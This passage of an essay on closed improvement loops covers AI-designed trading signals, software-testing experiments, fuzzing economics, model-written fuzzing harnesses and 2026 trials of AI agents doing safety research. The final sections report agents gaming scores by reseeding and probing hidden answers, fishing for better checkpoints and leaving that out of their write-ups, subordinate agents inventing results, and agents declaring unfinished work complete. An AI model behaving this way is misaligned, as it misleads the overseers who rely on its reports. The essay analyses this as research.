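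The settlement required Knight to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed software and controlled its trading (SEC, 2013). So an outside regulator forced the broader inquiry that Knight's own staff had not made.

### AI systems that propose trading signals

Knight's router only carried out orders, but some investment firms now use AI to improve their trading by finding new strategies. Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025) reported that a unit of Man Group had built AlphaGPT, a system meant to imitate how its researchers develop trading signals (rules for predicting prices).

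Gary Collier, Man Group's chief technology officer, described the process on a podcast recorded in July 2026 (transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *One of the World’s Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*). Some AI agents read academic papers and descriptions of data, looking for an economic idea worth testing. Others write the code, fetch the market data and run a backtest, which calculates how the idea would have performed in the past. A third group evaluates the results. A committee of people then decides whether the company can use the model to trade clients' money.

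A system that tests ideas this quickly can easily accept worthless ones. If it tried 1,000 worthless signals and accepted any that passed a test with a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 would pass by luck. Man Group tries to prevent this by making the AI state its hypothesis and explain the economic reason for it before the backtest. In AI Street's *Inside Man Group’s AlphaGPT*, the portfolio manager Ziang Fang said that neither people nor AI may reverse a signal after seeing the results. This prevents one kind of cheating, but a worthless idea with a plausible explanation can still pass by chance, so the risk also depends on how many ideas are tested.

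Fang said that people review every step, in addition to giving final approval, and that developers inspect the code line by line before using it. After a signal goes live, monitoring tools compare its performance with the earlier research and track how fast it fades. Programs can handle one kind of anomaly, a signal that earns less than expected, because Man Group knew in advance to watch for it.

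Fang's team also had the AI repeat research on datasets that people had already analysed. It worked much faster and suggested some ideas that the team had not considered. This is weak evidence against the view that machines have no source of new ideas, because Fang gave no numbers and some of these ideas may have come from papers that the model had read and the team had not. Fang also thought that much of the subtler research still needed human judgment and intuition.

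It is unclear how many of the AI's ideas have reached the market. Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* reported in 2025 that the company had approved several dozen signals for live trading. A year later, Collier said that 15 or 20 models had gone through the whole process. A model may combine several signals, or the two figures may refer to different things. Either way, a committee that also judges human research approved some of the AI's ideas.

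None of these accounts gives the returns that the approved signals earned, which is the result that matters most. Their figures cover time saved and AI use instead. FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026) reports that agents cut the time for one kind of company analysis by 80%, with people still involved. Man Group's use of AI, measured by the amount of text its models process, grew 86-fold between January and July 2026. One of the podcast's presenters remarked that such a large increase must eventually affect costs or income.

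Bridgewater has given AI a larger role in decisions but still relies on people. When the firm launched its AI fund, Fortune (2024) reported that people would help with tasks such as managing risk and acquiring data. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the McCombs School of Business, says that a portfolio manager must sign off on any trade Bridgewater's system suggests. It also says that these funds are not using language models to generate buy and sell signals autonomously, which is hard to reconcile with Man Group's account unless "autonomously" means without human approval.

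Bridgewater's long-term aim is an artificial investor that can do everything its human investors do. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the company writes that a strong investor's judgment is hard to put into words and usually takes many years to develop. It is therefore trying to teach models by having them replicate that judgment, much as Toyota is digitally analysing the skills of its craftspeople. If this works, it will transfer what Bridgewater's investors already know to the models, but it won't show that the models can acquire the judgment that next decade's markets will require.

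Other firms limit AI at an earlier stage. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reported in October 2026 that Citadel, another large American hedge fund company, encourages its company research teams to use AI to challenge their ideas, but not to let it form investment theses on its own. At the same event, Man Group's chief investment officer, Greg Bond, warned of "cognitive surrender", meaning employees coming to depend too much on AI output. A committee this dependent on AI would still approve every signal, but its approval would add very little.

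Fang sees an advantage in AI's distance from the team, because colleagues who work together start to think alike, while the model learns from them without working beside them. That distance preserves the kind of disagreement March's organisations needed in order to learn. But a model whose ideas differ from those of Man Group's researchers may still produce much the same ideas as the models at other firms. McCombs School of Business warns that dozens of funds using the same two or three models and the same data will end up holding the same investments. If so, each new signal would lose its value sooner, because many competitors would find it at about the same time. Tushara Fernando, Man Group's head of data and AI, expects some signals to become widely known in this way, but thinks the firm's private data and access to hard-to-trade markets will preserve part of its advantage.

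## Experiments, surveys and long-run records in software testing

Like a trading signal that competitors copy, a software test loses its value over time. Once programmers have fixed the bugs it can detect, running it again finds nothing new. Testing is easier to study than trading or car-making because researchers can plant known defects in a program, give copies to many people or machines, and count how many each one finds.

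### Checking and exploring

An automated check runs a program on inputs that someone chose in advance and compares the result with what they expected. It might type some words into a text editor, save the file and confirm that the words are there. A person exploring the editor decides what to try next after seeing what just happened, and may notice something they weren't looking for. In jEdit, a text editor that researchers have used in several experiments, saving a file could add an extra line break at the end. The check would still pass unless someone had specified what should follow the last word.

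An article on CMCrossroads, a software-development site, points out that testers miss some bugs because no test triggers them and others because nobody notices when a test does. Machines are good at triggering bugs because they can run thousands of tests overnight, but Toyota's claim is mostly about noticing them.

Boris Beizer, who wrote a standard textbook on testing, compared bugs to insects that survive a pesticide. Any testing method leaves behind the bugs it can't find, like the 20 unmeasured defects that the factory optimiser never reduced. Checks stay useful because programmers keep changing the program and breaking things that used to work. But a falling count of discovered bugs, like a falling number of andon pulls, may mean either that there are fewer problems or that fewer are being caught. A reader commenting on the Google Testing Blog (2009) added that testers often use methods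 that don't target the bugs they want to eliminate.

### Testers with and without a script

In 2007 Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius ran a controlled experiment in which 79 software engineering students tested the text editor jEdit, with extra defects planted in it. Each student tested one set of features by following test cases they had written beforehand and another by exploring without test cases. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) describes this experiment and a repeat of it with 51 students from a later year. Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues used the same editor in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (2014), but they added 24 professionals and had each person test in only one way.

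| | 2007 experiment | Repeat | Afzal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 79 students | 51 students | 46 students, 24 professionals |
| Time spent writing test cases | About 7 hours, beforehand | About 14 hours, beforehand | Part of the 90 minutes |
| Time spent testing | 90 minutes each way | No limit | 90 minutes in all |
| Defects per person, exploring | 7.0 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| Defects per person, scripted | 6.4 | 6.1 | 1.8 |

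The first two experiments showed no clear difference between exploratory and scripted testing. Exploratory testing did slightly better under a time limit and slightly worse without one, but either result could be due to chance. In the third, the exploratory group found 292 defects and the scripted group found 64, but the scripted group had to spend part of the session writing its test cases, which probably explains much of the gap.

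Difficult defects did make up a larger share of what explorers found in the third experiment. About 35% of their defects appeared only under a combination of two or more inputs or actions, compared with 21% of the scripted group's. Explorers found 30 defects that needed a combination of at least three, while the scripted group found no more than two. Among the explorers, professionals found about 10 defects each and students found 7.5, but this difference was also not statistically significant.

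The repeat experiment gives a better idea of the time involved. Exploratory testing took an average of 4.6 hours and scripted testing took 19.5, including 14.1 spent writing the test cases. If a machine could then run the scripts without any human effort, writing them would take less time than exploring the same features four times. This comparison leaves out the work of automating and maintaining the scripts, and the machine's later runs would find only new defects of kinds the scripts could detect.

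Michael Bolton, a testing consultant, thought the 2007 study had serious problems. In DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, he objected that writers on exploratory testing often treat it as a technique. Its advocates consider it an approach that can be applied to any technique. In practice, testing can be partly scripted and partly exploratory. In *Exploratory Testing* (2017), which drew on four Swedish companies, experienced testers rewrote an existing test case at several levels of freedom between fully scripted and fully free.

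The blurring matters because people carried out the scripts in all three experiments. A student following a test case could still notice that something else on the screen looked wrong, which a machine comparing one output could not. None of the experiments included such a machine. They also tested each version of the editor only once, so they measured how well each approach worked the first time and could not show Beizer's effect, which appears when testers use the same method repeatedly.

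They do suggest that several testers find more defects than one tester working longer. In the repeat, the two feature sets contained 48 known defects between them. A student exploring one set found five or six, roughly a quarter of its defects, but the students together found 40 of the 48 by exploring. Those who reported exploring for longer found hardly any more. One person may easily see a defect that another overlooks, and March's simulated organisation needed people with different beliefs for a similar reason.

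### What testers expected of automation

Older industrial studies suggest that adding more automated tests of the same kind brought small gains. *One evaluation of model-based testing and its automation* (2017), first presented in 2005, compared tests for a car's network controller. People built a simplified model of how the controller should behave, and a program generated tests from it. These tests detected as many errors as an equal number of tests that people wrote from the model. A set of generated tests six times as large detected only 11% more errors.

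People can also discover defects while working on automated tests. *Maintenance of Automated Test Suites in Industry* (2016) followed a company whose tests operated its software through the screen, much as a user would. Staff found eight defects while maintaining or running the tests, including some that appeared so rarely that manual testing was very unlikely to find them. Repairing a failing test requires someone to look at the program again, so the maintenance that companies regard as a cost of automation also gives people a chance to notice problems.

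Most testers of that period thought people would remain necessary. Itkonen and Mäntylä's evidence that automated testing would never completely replace manual testing includes a 2005 report by Berner, Weber and Keller, which drew lessons from five sample projects. *Benefits and Limitations of Automated Software Testing* (Rafi, Moses and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey in which 92 of 115 practitioners rejected the statement that automated testing fully replaces manual testing, and only seven agreed. They were much more divided on whether automation finds many faults, with 47 saying it did, 33 saying it didn't, and the rest neutral.

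About 59% also agreed that automated testing "cannot find complex bugs as manual testing does". But the same survey item included the claim that automation takes less effort from developers, so some may have been agreeing with that part. More than half the respondents worked in quality assurance and had a stake in the future of manual testing, while some came from online forums about test automation, which may have attracted enthusiasts. These were also opinions about the tools of 2012, most of which re-ran checks that people had written.

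Companies still do a lot of testing by hand. Haas, Nömmer and colleagues (2024) report in *Optimization of automated and manual software tests* that one run of their industrial partners' automated tests takes a working week on average, and one run of the manual tests takes five person-months. These figures don't measure how much people discover, since much manual testing consists of following scripts. Haas (2025) adds that people also decide when testing is complete and watch for risks such as changes that no test has covered. DORA's *Test automation*, guidance from a Google research programme on software delivery, recommends running automated tests first and then having people explore the software that passes.

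### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing is a kind of automated testing that doesn't need anyone to think of the individual tests. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. The type that Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2016), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing As Markov Chain*, describe works as follows:

1. Someone writes a harness, a short piece of code that passes data to the part of the software under test.
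2. The fuzzer takes a sample input, such as a valid image file, and changes it slightly at random.
3. It runs the software on the changed input and records which parts of the code were used.
4. If the input reached new code, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes. Otherwise it throws the input away.
5. If the software crashes, the fuzzer saves the input so that programmers can reproduce the problem.

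A machine running 1,000 tests a second tries 86 million inputs a day. Almost all of them are useless, but *An Overview of High Volume Automated Testing* explains that many weak tests can together expose problems that individually crafted tests miss, such as those that depend on a long sequence of events or unusual timing.

A fuzzer is less rigid than a fixed set of checks because its next input depends on which parts of the program earlier inputs reached. In March's terms, it explores. But it doesn't check whether the program's output is correct. If an image viewer showed every photograph upside down without crashing, the fuzzer would report nothing.

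### The rising cost of the next bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much more a fuzzer finds with more machines. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time in total. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. But finding more bugs in a given time required exponentially more machines, with each additional bug requiring a multiple of the number needed for the last.

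The reason is that some bugs are far harder to hit than others. If a random input triggers bug *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the number of bugs a fuzzer can expect to have found after *n* inputs is

Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*].

Suppose one input in a thousand triggers the first bug, one in ten thousand triggers the second, one in a hundred thousand triggers the third, and so on. Each bug then takes about ten times as many inputs to find as the one before, so every tenfold increase in inputs finds roughly one more bug. Real fuzzers adapt to the inputs they keep, so the probability of triggering each bug, *p*ᵢ, changes as they run, but the experiments showed much the same pattern.

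Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical example in which Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, and Google runs the same fuzzers on 100 times as many for a month and finds five. If each of those bugs raised the requirement by the same factor, it was about 2.5:

| New bugs found | Machines needed | Machines added for the latest bug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | |
| 1 | 63,000 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 158,000 | 95,000 |
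| 3 | 396,000 | 238,000 |
| 4 | 995,000 | 599,000 |
| 5 | 2,500,000 | 1,505,000 |

The fifth bug takes about 40 times as many extra machines as the first. The next five would require 250 million machines.

These are extrapolations. Böhme and Falk represented additional machines by rescaling the times in their existing data, which assumes that machines share discoveries instantly and without overhead. Real machines coordinate less well, so testers would need more of them to get the same results. Most of the increases that Böhme and Falk measured were also well below a thousandfold.

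Many of the programs in their sample had already reached this stage. When the researchers started fuzzers from the sample inputs that projects had collected, the fuzzers often stopped reaching anything new within minutes. The researchers had to delete those inputs to have any progress to measure.

A company may therefore decide to stop fuzzing before it has found every bug. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of more fuzzing, including the pay of the people who sort and fix what it finds, with the cost of patching flaws after release. Further learning can cost more than it is worth, as in one of Wang's simulations.

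By 2020, according to Böhme and Falk, Google's fuzzing had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. The published total for OSS-Fuzz, the free Google service that tests the open-source projects, was 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects in May 2025. Its bug count had grown about four and a half times and its number of projects about six times, so the average per project fell from roughly 70 to 50. This suggests that much of the growth came from giving the fuzzers new software to test. It doesn't prove that the older projects had run out of bugs to find, because the fuzzers have had less time to find bugs in the newer ones.

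### New harnesses, written by people and then by models

Böhme and Falk's result applies to a fuzzer that stays the same. For most of fuzzing's history, people restarted progress by changing something. In 2016, for example, Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury saw that AFL, a popular fuzzer, spent most of its time on the same few paths through a program, so they made it favour rarely used paths. In 24-hour runs, the new version exposed three previously unreported vulnerabilities that the original missed, and exposed six others seven times faster.

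More often, people wrote a new harness. A fuzzer can run for years without reaching code that its harness never calls, so one new harness may help more than adding thousands of machines. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* describes automated bug-finding as a search that needs little human interaction once someone has done the initial work. It also presents an assembly-line process for the human work, in which teams cover many targets before studying any one in depth, and reports evidence that this made them more effective.

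There were never enough people to write all the harnesses. Google said in 2023 that OSS-Fuzz reached only about 30% of the code in an average project. It then tried having a language model write harnesses. Software identified functions that the existing harnesses barely reached and prompted the model to write code to test them. If the new harness didn't compile, the model received the error message and tried again. In a small library called tinyxml2, the share of code reached rose from 38% to 69% with no one intervening. Google estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to match this, and that doing this by hand for every project would take several years.

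By November 2024 Google had used fuzzing harnesses written by language models on 272 projects. The harnesses reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code and found 26 new vulnerabilities. One was in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic and had been fuzzed continuously for years. Google thought this flaw had probably been there for two decades and that no existing human-written harness could have exposed it.

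This bears directly on Toyota's claim, because a program extended a closed loop that had stalled, which only people had done before. But people had decided that the program should look for unreached code. Coverage can also mislead, because a fuzzer may run a line millions of times without creating the conditions under which it fails.

### Models that look for flaws themselves

In August 2025 DARPA, the American defence research agency, finished a two-year competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs totalling 54 million lines of code. To get credit, a system had to supply an input that triggered the flaw. The seven finalists, most of which combined fuzzers with language models, found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches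 for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

The patches matter at least as much as the discoveries. Finding a cause and removing it are the second and third steps of improvement, and in most of the factory and trading records, people did both. In the competition, machines did both from start to finish, and tests checked that each patched program still worked.

The teams had found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 in the semifinal a year earlier. The two rounds used different programs, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but DARPA also reported higher success rates. Although the systems were improving other people's software, engineers were responsible for much of the improvement in the systems themselves, since the teams spent the year rebuilding them and had better language models to build on.

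By 2026 models were finding flaws in programs that people and fuzzers had examined for decades. In February Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, said that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. In April it reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The model had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

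Anthropic reported that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The whole search took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings. The cost of the whole search is therefore the figure to compare with a human researcher's pay.

Two searches of the Firefox browser give a rough idea of how much a new model adds. In two weeks, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 more that Mozilla said an early version of Mythos Preview had found. The second search may have been much larger, so the 12-to-one ratio doesn't measure how much better the model was. But under Böhme and Falk's law, repeating the first search with a few times the computing power would have found only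 a handful more vulnerabilities, so the change of model probably accounts for much of the increase. Mozilla said it had seen no bug among the 271 that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* predicts that this will continue. AISLE sells AI tools for finding such flaws and has found many in OpenSSL, so it benefits if more remain. The paper argues that each new model makes it possible to find some flaws that couldn't be found before, and reveals harder ones behind them. It says this is why years of fuzzing never found all the flaws in OpenSSL, and that the number of flaws is finite but testers are nowhere near finding them all. If so, Beizer's pesticide effect still applies to each model, and progress depends on how quickly new models arrive.

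### Why a machine could do the noticing

AI has taken over much of the noticing for one large class of software flaws, those in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. That contradicts what most testers expected in 2012. The models got better, but the work also suited them. A crash shows clearly that something is wrong, and anyone with the same input can confirm it. A thousand bad guesses from a model therefore do little harm, because a machine throws out the ones that don't produce a crash. Anthropic said it concentrated on memory errors in its February search partly because they were easy to confirm this way.

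People did a lot to create that signal. Many memory errors cause no visible trouble at the time, so a test could once trigger one without anybody noticing. Around 2012 engineers at Google released AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program and stops it as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. This is jidoka applied to software. As with Toyoda's loom, only faults that someone defined in advance trigger a stop. AddressSanitizer made fuzzers much more effective without changing how they generated inputs.

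Software also meets most of the conditions that helped AlphaZero. A test takes a fraction of a second, and a flaw it finds is usually real because a copy of a program behaves like the original.

When no signal confirms that a bug report is true, a person has to decide, as in two cases involving curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In 2025 its maintainers received so many plausible but false AI-written reports that fewer than one security report in twenty turned out to be real, and at the end of January 2026 they stopped paying rewards for reports. Yet in September 2025 Joshua Rogers, a researcher using AI tools, sent them a long list of possible problems that led to about 50 fixes. His reports were probably more useful because he knew what he was doing and took some care over what he sent.

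Detecting wrong behaviour that doesn't cause a crash is harder to automate, because it requires some representation of what the program is meant to do. The tool in *Testora* (2025) attempts this by comparing how a program behaves before and after a proposed change, then using a language model to assess whether the programmer's description of the change implies that each difference was intended. It found 13 regressions, cases where a change had broken something, that developers had missed when they accepted the changes. By March 2025 the developers had confirmed ten and fixed eight.

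A program can detect some anomalies that don't cause a crash, provided someone has written down what they intended. The researchers still inspected every report by hand because the tool also raised false alarms. Developers closed one confirmed bug without repairing it because it was unlikely to matter in practice and the repair would have affected a lot of code. Whether a difference is a defect at all can depend on what users want, which testing the program alone can't determine. A jEdit user who is annoyed that the file dialog always opens in the wrong folder has found a problem that a fuzzer could keep missing however long it ran. An AI model can also give a harmful answer without crashing.

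## Trials of AI agents doing safety research

An AI model doesn't crash when it lies to its user, so researchers who want to fix that kind of failure have to build their own way to detect it. They usually build a benchmark, which is a set of test questions and a method for scoring the model's answers. With a benchmark, a closed loop could in principle do safety research much as a fuzzer searches for bugs. In 2026, several groups tried this with automated researchers, which are AI agents or teams of agents that propose, run and interpret experiments.

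### A weak teacher and a strong student

A long-standing problem in AI safety is how people could train a model more capable than themselves, since they often could not tell whether its answers were right. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem with two models. A small model labels training examples, getting many of them wrong, and a larger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the larger model to perform as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

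At Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The models had to pick the better of two chat replies, and the score was the share of the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (*s* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*),

where *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *s* is the student's, and *c* is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose *w* is 60% and *c* is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time then scores 0.23, and one that is right 79.4% of the time scores 0.97. These accuracies are invented, but the two scores are the real ones. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four known methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

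The comparison was uneven because the agents worked for a combined 800 hours, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112. The people were also adjusting existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The trial is therefore good evidence that agents can improve a method quickly and cheaply, but weaker evidence that they are better at it than people with the same time and freedom.

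The gains carried over only partly to other settings. The agents' best method also worked for judging maths and coding answers, but a second method failed on coding. When the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they set up this last test badly.

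People helped by giving each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from. Without this, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made slower progress, like the organisations in March's simulation that agreed too early. But in development runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps did worse than agents with no set workflow.

The agents also cheated. Some trained a model many times with different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and after they patched the system, the agents found new ones. The researchers could not have detected the cheating from the score alone, because every trick raised it.

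### Ten known failures and 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made cheating harder and used a larger human comparison in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The study covered ten well-known alignment failures, such as deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model, and each attempt was given about half an hour on one chip.

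A separate program scored each retrained model on three to five benchmarks whose questions the agents never saw. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of one gap and 10% of the other gives √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. Closing 50% of one gap and none of the other gives zero, so a method had to improve the model's score on every benchmark. The program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

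For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not been optimising. It usually held up in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement did not generalise. Having several different measures seems to have given this closed loop some protection against stalling as the factory optimiser did with its unmeasured defects.

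For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not test their ideas and revise them. The agents also had more attempts. Their winner was the best of about 150 methods, while people supplied about four ideas per failure. If every idea had the same chance of being the best, the agents would win any one contest 97% of the time and all seven about 82% of the time. In three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. But being able to try 150 ideas at about $4 an hour is a real advantage, even if each idea is no better than a person's.

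Guidance from the same researchers made no clear difference. Thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong trial, where varied directions helped. The newer agents may need less help, or they may have got enough variety from the survey of published research that every agent read first. Because of that survey, even the unguided agents had plenty of human ideas to draw on.

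When novelty was not required, the agents were not very original. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel enough. The winning methods received higher novelty ratings than the human ideas (64 vs. 36 for sycophancy and 66 vs. 41 for power-seeking). In the open-ended audits, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. The higher novelty ratings count against the idea that machines have no source of new ideas, to the extent that an AI model's ratings of novelty can be trusted.

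The study also included a test closer to a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, which probably inflated the 65% score.

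These runs lasted at most two days for the small models, and some stopped earlier because progress had levelled off. They show a closed loop improving quickly from a low starting point. It would take much longer to establish whether the loop would find a second wave of improvements, as Fanuc's engineers did when they redesigned their factory. Chen and colleagues also point out that more time would not help with new or rare failures, because these have no benchmark for the agents to optimise against.

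### Failing to match a human discovery

Agents did much worse in a trial by the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method. People had recently done this with a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither agent had seen the paper describing it. Each agent got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

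On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But it slowed training, and achieved only 15% in the same amount of time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models then made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a higher score by chance, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also presented borrowed ideas as more original than they were. A company using such agents would need someone to check every result, which would use up some of the time saved.

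The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human technique. Both did better but did not match the original's results. Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty, since Astra rebuilt part of the technique and Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several poor results.

### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One question was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission, instead of using a fixed score.

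They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the original authors found their opening ideas reasonable and close to their own first attempts. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and ended up defending narrow negative findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded all six of its approaches within 14 hours and did not look for more, although it had 110 hours left.

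Across about fifteen rounds of revision, an AI reviewer built into the system never recommended accepting a paper, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats. In terms of the four steps of improvement, the system noticed the problem and partly identified the cause, but failed to make a change that would remove it. More time might not have helped, since both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

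Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI would soon take over AI research. Still, when one study was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent failed in much the same way.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Task | Judged by | Human comparison | Result |
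|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Train a strong model from weak labels | Fixed score | Two people tuning known methods for a week | 0.97 against 0.23 |
| Chen and colleagues | Reduce ten known failures | Several fixed benchmarks | 30 ideas that their authors could not test | Agents ahead on all seven failures compared |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a better training method | Fixed score | A published method that worked | 15% of the human gain from one model, none from the other |
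| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer the question of an unpublished paper | The paper's authors | Months of work by the authors | Both rejected |

The usual explanation is that agents do well with a fixed benchmark and badly on open questions, and it fits three of the four trials. An agent with a benchmark learns within an hour whether an idea worked. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, whether an experiment was large enough to be conclusive, and when to start again.

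Epoch's trial fits this explanation less well, because its agents also had a number to raise. They also had plenty of computing power. Epoch allowed 3,000 chip-hours, while the 150 half-hour attempts in Chen and colleagues' study add up to about 75. A likelier reason for the poor result is that Epoch started from a method that people had already improved a great deal, so few easy gains remained.

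The human baseline also gets harder to beat further down the table. Published methods are the ideas that succeeded, and the comparison leaves out the many human ideas that failed. The same agent could therefore beat a researcher's untested idea from a single day and lose to the best result of a whole field. That would be enough to produce much of the contrast, even if it made no difference whether a task was fixed or open.

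The results of all four trials are also going out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the evaluation organisation METR, also reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

### What people contributed

If agents are good at raising a score, people may be most useful in choosing which score to raise. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested this at Meta by having an agent build benchmarks for other AI agents. A benchmark that every model passes is of little use, so they measured success by how low the models scored. The agent could cheat by making the tasks impossible, so each task needed a reference solution that passed the task's own test, and an AI judge had to find the benchmark valid and fair.

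The researchers varied how much direction a person gave. One of the benchmarks asked whether an author's reply to a reviewer really dealt with the reviewer's criticism. These were the models' scores on it, out of 100, with the agent's unaided benchmark for comparison:

| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98 |
| One sentence on what to test | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
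| Detailed instructions and chosen sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Muse Spark also built the benchmark, and with detailed help it produced tasks that it could not do itself. Nemotron and Opus 5 did not help build it, so the tasks are unlikely to have merely exploited quirks of Meta's models.

People could also help a stalled agent improve. In a benchmark about finding hidden bugs in training code, where lower scores are better, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92 after five rounds. The researchers then split the run in two. The agent reached 88.1 when it continued alone and 64.2 when a person gave it three instructions, such as to use complete program files instead of excerpts.

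The evidence is limited in places. The unaided result comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own topic, so the topic may explain some of the difference. The detailed help combined instructions with source material, and the material may account for most of the effect. On another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, Opus 5's score fell only from 90.7 with one-sentence help to 84.4 with detailed help.

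Even so, the result suggests why guidance was valuable here but useless in Chen and colleagues' study. There, people had built the benchmarks before the agents started, so the agents only had to find methods that raised the scores. Li and colleagues' agents had to decide what to measure and how, which is closer to what Argyris called double-loop learning. One sentence of guidance from a person barely helped with that, so the specific knowledge in the longer instructions probably made the difference.

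### Do agents notice odd results?

Toyota's claim is most plausible for the step of noticing an anomaly, but few experiments test it directly. Kirgis and colleagues' logs contain some encouraging examples. When one agent repeated its analysis on a second model and the main finding seemed to reverse, it checked the statistics and found an error. It might have been less careful with a result that supported its paper, as people often are, but the agent in the other study ran a comparison that overturned its main claim and accepted the outcome. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misreported results. The agent in charge caught every one, but it was looking for such problems because it had instructions to double-check their work.

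Agents did worse when they had to notice that something was missing. *Agent Refactor Reporting*, by assay, tested coding agents on a finished reorganisation of a real program from which one behaviour check had been removed. The agents also received a log in which an earlier session had declared the work complete. When the code had only moved to new files, and the log showed the old and new versions side by side, agents restored the check in all 36 sessions. In a large rewrite, they restored it in 8 of 74 and often reported that everything was finished. The study covers code and comes from a little-known source, but research data can have the same kind of gap, such as a control condition that nobody ran.

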